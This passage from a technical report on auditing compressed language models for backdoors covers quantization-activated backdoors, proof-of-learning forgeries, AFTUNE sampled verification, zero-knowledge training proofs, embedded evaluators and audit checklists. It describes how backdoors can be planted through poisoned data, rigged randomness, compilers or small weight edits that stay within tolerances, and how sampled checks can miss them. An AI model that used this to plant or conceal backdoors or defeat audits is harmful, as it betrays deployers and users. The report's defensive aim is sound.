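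Correcting every direction gave the best results, but it raised the quantized models' average memory use from 2.81 gigabytes to 4.90 across the four models. The source models averaged 9.74 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, so they would take about 4.87 at 16 bits. A deployer with enough memory for the full repair could therefore run the 16-bit source model instead, and would have no compression-activated backdoor to repair. The version with 32 directions is more practical because it needs only 2.90 gigabytes.

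After *ReQOR*'s full repair, an attack that made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse harmless requests still succeeded about 11% of the time. In two difficult cases, the attack's success rate with 32 directions varied between 1% and 11% depending on which ordinary prompts Seo and colleagues used. The main tests covered models with at most about 3 billion weights and three formats, none of them GGUF. Seo and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and nobody has yet repeated it.

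A backdoor that needed both quantization and a secret phrase to activate could be harder to repair, because the important differences might hardly appear on 50 ordinary prompts. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a related case, attacks designed to keep the differences small on harmless inputs.

### When the source model is bad or missing

Seo and colleagues found that *ReQOR* did little harm to the performance of clean models, so a deployer can apply it without first deciding whether a model has a backdoor. In this respect it resembles washing one's hands. But it relies on the source model as a standard of good behaviour. If it corrected every possible direction in a module, the output would be

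Q(x) + [F(x) − Q(x)] = F(x)

which is exactly what the source module gives. A perfect repair would therefore reproduce the source model, including its faults.

One of the attacked models, a version of Gemma-2-2B, complied with 67% of harmful requests even before quantization. Seo and colleagues left it out of their averages because the source model was no longer a sound reference. That is reasonable in a study of repairs, but a deployer would have to discover the fault before knowing that the repair was unsuitable. In this case, testing the source model with a set of harmful requests would have revealed the fault.

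An ordinary backdoor with a secret trigger is much harder to notice. It is already active in the source model, so restoring the source's calculations can preserve it, or strengthen it if compression had weakened it. To rule out such a backdoor, the deployer has to examine the source model with the same detectors, which have the same blind spots. Repairing the compressed model therefore removes the need to detect backdoors that compression activates, but not those already active in the source.

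If the deployer has only a compressed file, *ReQOR* can't measure any differences. QVec, FlipGuard and QuantGuard also need the original weights, because without them nobody can calculate a rounding error or reconsider how to round a weight. Substituting a public model with a similar name for the original is risky. If somebody fine-tuned that public model before compressing it, the differences will include everything the model learned from fine-tuning, and the repair may remove abilities the deployer wanted.

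## Evidence about training and the terms of an audit

A deployer who wants to rule out a backdoor in the source model has to learn something about how the trainer trained the model. The trainer could record the training so that others can replay it, or prove mathematically that it ran as described. A trainer who is unwilling to do either could still let an outsider inspect the training.

### Replaying the training

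Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a replayable record, mainly so that a company could show that it had trained a disputed model itself. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and notes which examples went into each step, along with hashes of the data and the training settings. To check a stretch of the training, a tester loads the weights saved at step t and repeats the next k steps with the same examples. The stretch passes if

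distance(W, W′) < δ

where W is the set of weights that the trainer saved at step t + k, W′ is the set that the tester arrived at, and δ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The check needs a tolerance because training on graphics processors rarely gives exactly the same numbers twice.

Jia and colleagues tried several ways of forging a record and concluded that a forgery would take at least as much work as the training itself. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce a passing record with much less work. A group that included several of the original team (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then found, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, that those forgeries either couldn't be reproduced or failed once the tester chose stricter settings. But the group also made its own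 forgeries, which passed under many settings and took even less work.

One difficulty is setting the tolerance, δ. Nobody can say precisely how far two honest runs may diverge, so a tester can't choose a δ that accepts every honest step and rejects everything else. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better theory of how deep networks learn.

A trainer can also try to remove the differences between the results that different machines compute. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer calculates in higher precision and stores rounding decisions for an auditor to use on other hardware. This slows training and takes up storage. The auditor also needs the weights, so a trainer with a secret model must find an auditor that the client trusts too. The paper suggests that a client could have two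 competing training companies audit each other.

### AFTUNE

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE for clients who never get to see the weights. The client pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and supplies the training data and settings. The company does the training and may want to cut corners, or may have an employee who wants to plant a backdoor. The system works as follows:

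1. Before agreeing any contract, the company publishes a hash of the model it will start from. The client computes hashes of the training data.
2. The company divides the training into blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps, for example four layers over eight steps.
3. The company trains at nearly normal speed on its usual hardware. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, including the weights at the start and end, and sends the client their hashes.
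4. After the training has finished, the client chooses some blocks to check.
5. A program inside a trusted execution environment loads the saved numbers for a chosen block and confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with the saved ones. The client learns only whether the block passed.

The company computes the hashes itself, so they prove nothing on their own. But each block's output is the next block's input, so a company that falsified one block would have to make the neighbouring blocks match. The blocks can be traced back to the published starting model and the client's own data, which the company can't change afterwards.

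The chance of catching a dishonest company follows the same formula as checking a random sample of a compressed file. If the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten of them gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it tampers with a single block, the chance is only 1%. Cheating to save money is fairly easy to catch because it affects many blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of exposing a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps.

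A company that secretly adds poisoned examples affects fewer blocks, but the client knows where to look because the examples have to enter through the first layers. Jin and colleagues consider a published attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. With 16 examples per step and four steps per block, these would affect at least 22 of the blocks that receive input. Checking a tenth of those input blocks would catch the company 90% of the time. Someone who edits the weights directly can confine the change to one block, so the client must check every block to be sure of finding it.

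Jin and colleagues measured the added time and storage on small jobs of 2,048 examples. With blocks of four layers by eight steps, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 76 seconds instead of 63 and produced 146 gigabytes of saved data. Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested, took 135 seconds instead of 115 and produced 206 gigabytes. Storage grows with the length of the training, so one pass over 100,000 examples with the smaller model would fill about 7 terabytes.

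Checking one block of the Llama job took 48 seconds inside the protected environment. Checking all of the roughly 128 blocks on one machine would take about 100 minutes, plus up to half an hour to prepare them. Including preparation, that is about a hundred times as long as the fine-tuning job took, though several machines could share the work.

AFTUNE still relies on a tolerance, because the protected environment uses different processors from the ones that did the training. The smallest weight changes that Jin and colleagues found could plant a backdoor were far larger than the differences due to rounding. A more thorough search might find smaller ones, and Liu and Tsai found a small targeted change that escaped a tolerance-based test of compressed files. Jin and colleagues also found that, for checking a model's answers rather than its training, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 left enough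 room for harmful changes, and they recommend at least 32 bits for such checks.

The audit's protection against backdoors is weakest at the starting model. Jin and colleagues argue that a company can't prepare an attack on a particular client before there is a contract. But the company could still publish the hash of a starting model with a backdoor meant for all its clients, and every block of the later fine-tuning would pass.

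### Proving the training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing its private numbers. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights and data so that nobody can swap them later. Unlike AFTUNE, this method doesn't require anyone to trust a hardware maker.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main techniques. Training consists largely of multiplying grids of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the tester check a sum without adding up its terms. In each round the tester sends a random number, and the trainer's reply reduces the claim to one about half as many terms. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds, and a trainer who began with a false total would almost certainly fail one of the tester's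 checks. For operations that aren't sums, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Early systems handled only small networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that took less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights. Among the existing systems that Xia and colleagues list, the largest model with proofs of its training steps has 13 billion weights. That result is from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system since renamed VeriLoRA.

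zkLoRA reaches that size by proving only the training of an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Even so, each step of a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes between 122 and 249 seconds to prove on one data-centre graphics processor. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving.

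Training a whole language model this way is out of reach for now. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, point out that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. They therefore leave out the training and prove only how the finished model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how likely the model is to refuse a harmful request.
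2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs and reveals them.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

The model should be fixed before the trainer sees the inputs, because otherwise the trainer could adjust it to do well on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on a 512-token input took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

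This gives a tester without the weights a trustworthy behavioural test, but the auditor's inputs won't include a secret trigger, so the test won't reveal what the trigger does. Liang and colleagues round the weights to whole numbers before proving anything, because decimals take a lot of computation to handle in a proof. The certificate therefore describes a quantized copy, and users may be running a different version.

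### What a correct record leaves out

Even if a trainer proves every step of the training, the data may still contain poisoned examples. The tester knows only which calculation turned which data into which weights. AFTUNE avoids this problem only because the client supplies the data. In the threat model of Tian and colleagues, the trainer chooses the data, so replaying the training faithfully would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

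A record helps much more if the tester can also read the data. The tester can then use the screening methods described earlier and look through the examples for odd phrases that always lead to the same answer. But a zero-knowledge proof is designed to keep the data hidden. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a compromise called ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. An auditor could find out how many examples contain a certain phrase without seeing any of them, but would have to think of the phrase first.

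Clean data may not be enough either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in simple networks by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, leaving the data and the training method unchanged. A complete record would have to show where these numbers came from, and the trainer shouldn't be able to choose them alone.

A record of training also doesn't cover what happens to a model afterwards. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues studied backdoors inserted when a compiler turns a finished network into machine code for a particular processor. Such a backdoor leaves no trace in the training data or the weights because it doesn't exist until the compiler runs. Even if a tester replayed the whole training and matched every weight in the file, the program that users run would still misbehave.

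Clifford and colleagues compared this with other known attacks at each stage from the raw data to the running program. They found that testers can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where an attacker inserts them. They advise people who use models in safety-critical work to reject precompiled models and compilers whose source nobody can check. llama.cpp runs the model in a GGUF file, so a tester needs trustworthy copies of both the program and the file. Running the model on the software that users will have may reveal this kind of fault.

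### Letting an outsider in

An outsider who works inside the trainer's company can see the data and the intermediate checkpoints, and talk to the people who made the decisions, without needing cryptography. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

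Auditors have reasons beyond backdoors to want evidence about training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often got to test only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A model can do harm earlier, while the company is using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo tests models for such risks and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the matter. But its argument also applies well to checking whether a trainer planted something in a model, because most of the information that would settle that question comes from before the final checkpoint.

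Anthropic has since begun to act on its commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

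OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as meeting a different commitment, the pledge companies made in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

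These arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what the evaluators see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

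Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. For a backdoor, a suitable claim might be that the company screened all its fine-tuning data by a stated method, which an evaluator with access to the data could check. Establishing that the model has no backdoor would be much harder, even with inside access.

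Access to the trainer also doesn't show evaluators what a third party later does to the weights. If a company serves a compressed version of its own model, the agreement should name that version so that evaluators examine the weights customers use.

Technical standards for recording a model's history only partly cover compression. The draft mentioned earlier, which Liu and Tsai examined, is an individual's proposal to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Among other things, it records how much error each layer may have, but a small targeted change could stay within such limits. Another format, CycloneDX ML-BOM, lists a model's components.

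An auditor working under an outside rule, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or Illinois's SB 315, should first find out whether the rule treats a compressed copy as the same model as the original or as a new one. If the copy counts as the same model, an assessment of the original could satisfy the rule even if no one has tested the compressed version that people run.

### Three audits

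An auditor signs a statement that other people will rely on, so the wording has to match the evidence. The table covers three common situations. In each one, the statement should include the hash of the file and the version of the software that ran it.

| | A firm outsources compression of its own model | A user downloads a volunteer's compressed copy of a public model | A buyer has only a vendor's compressed file |
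|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to request | The recipe, calibration input and build details; an attestation if nobody can repeat the method exactly; a replayable record if it involves training | The volunteer's 16-bit file, importance matrix, recipe and build details; the trainer's published weights | The source weights, or an attestation that links the file to them; the training record; reports by outside evaluators |
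| Checks, in order | 1. Confirm that the compressor used the weights the firm sent. 2. Repeat the compression, or check the attestation or record. 3. Compare the tokenizer and chat template. 4. Test the compressed model's behaviour. | 1. Rebuild the 16-bit file from the trainer's weights. 2. Rebuild the compressed file. 3. Compare the tokenizer and chat template. 4. Scan both models for backdoors. 5. Test the compressed model's behaviour. | 1. Record the file's hash. 2. Inspect the chat template. 3. Scan the weights for backdoors. 4. Test the model's behaviour. 5. Check any further evidence the vendor supplies. |
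| Strongest statement | "This file is the exact result of compressing the firm's model with these settings. It passed these tests." | "This file is the exact result of compressing the trainer's published weights with these settings. These scanners found no backdoor, and the file passed these tests." | "These scanners found no backdoor in this file, and it passed these tests. We could not check its origin." |
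| Risk that remains | Poisoned data or a bad starting model in the firm's own training; harmful calibration data, if the compressor chose it | A backdoor planted by the trainer, including one that compression activates; harmful calibration data | A backdoor with a secret trigger, planted by anyone who handled the model |

The firm is in the best position to check the compressed model because it did the training and has the source weights. It should supply its own importance matrix, since repeating the compression can't show whether somebody else's calibration data was harmless. But for an ordinary GGUF file, repeating the compression takes as much work as doing it, so the firm might as well make the file itself.

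Outsourcing makes more sense when the compression involves training, as in distillation or quantization-aware training. Repeating all of that work would cost the firm as much as it saved by outsourcing, but with a record like AFTUNE's it can check just a part. The firm can meet AFTUNE's main assumptions because it can supply both the training data and the starting model. It also owns the weights, so it could replay blocks on its own machines. However, Jin and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and adapters, so someone would still have to try the method on training that simulates rounding. If the firm has checked only a sample of the record, the auditor can't sign the statement in the table. The auditor could say at most that the checked blocks were correct and how likely the sample was to catch tampering of a given size.

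The user of a volunteer's file usually has no contract with the volunteer and has to work with whatever the volunteer has published. Some volunteers may use ggufpacker, a tool that Liu and Tsai describe. It packages the inputs to the compression, and its developers publish statements that certain files came out identical on different machines. If the records are incomplete and no common build reproduces the file, the auditor can't sign the first half of the statement but shouldn't accuse the volunteer of tampering. The user can then compress the trainer's weights with trusted tools instead of depending on the volunteer.

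A user of a public model can hardly ask the trainer for employee-like access, and few trainers publish enough to replay their training, so the scans in the fourth step are the only direct check on the trainer in this case. The auditor should name the scanners and the kinds of backdoor they cover, because "no backdoor found" means little without that information.

The buyer has the least evidence but can bargain before paying. A vendor who won't release the source weights may agree to have them tested in a trusted execution environment. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the vendor loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither side sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. The vendor should commit to one version of the model before the auditor chooses the questions,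 as in zkLLMPoT. If the vendor also had the compression attested, the buyer could confirm that the delivered file came from the tested model.

The signed statement should also give the number of random prompts tested and the upper limit that a clean result puts on how often the model misbehaves. It should say that this limit doesn't cover secret triggers, and it should list what the vendor declined to provide. The contract should require the vendor to announce every new version of the file, because a new version has a different hash and the statement doesn't apply to it.
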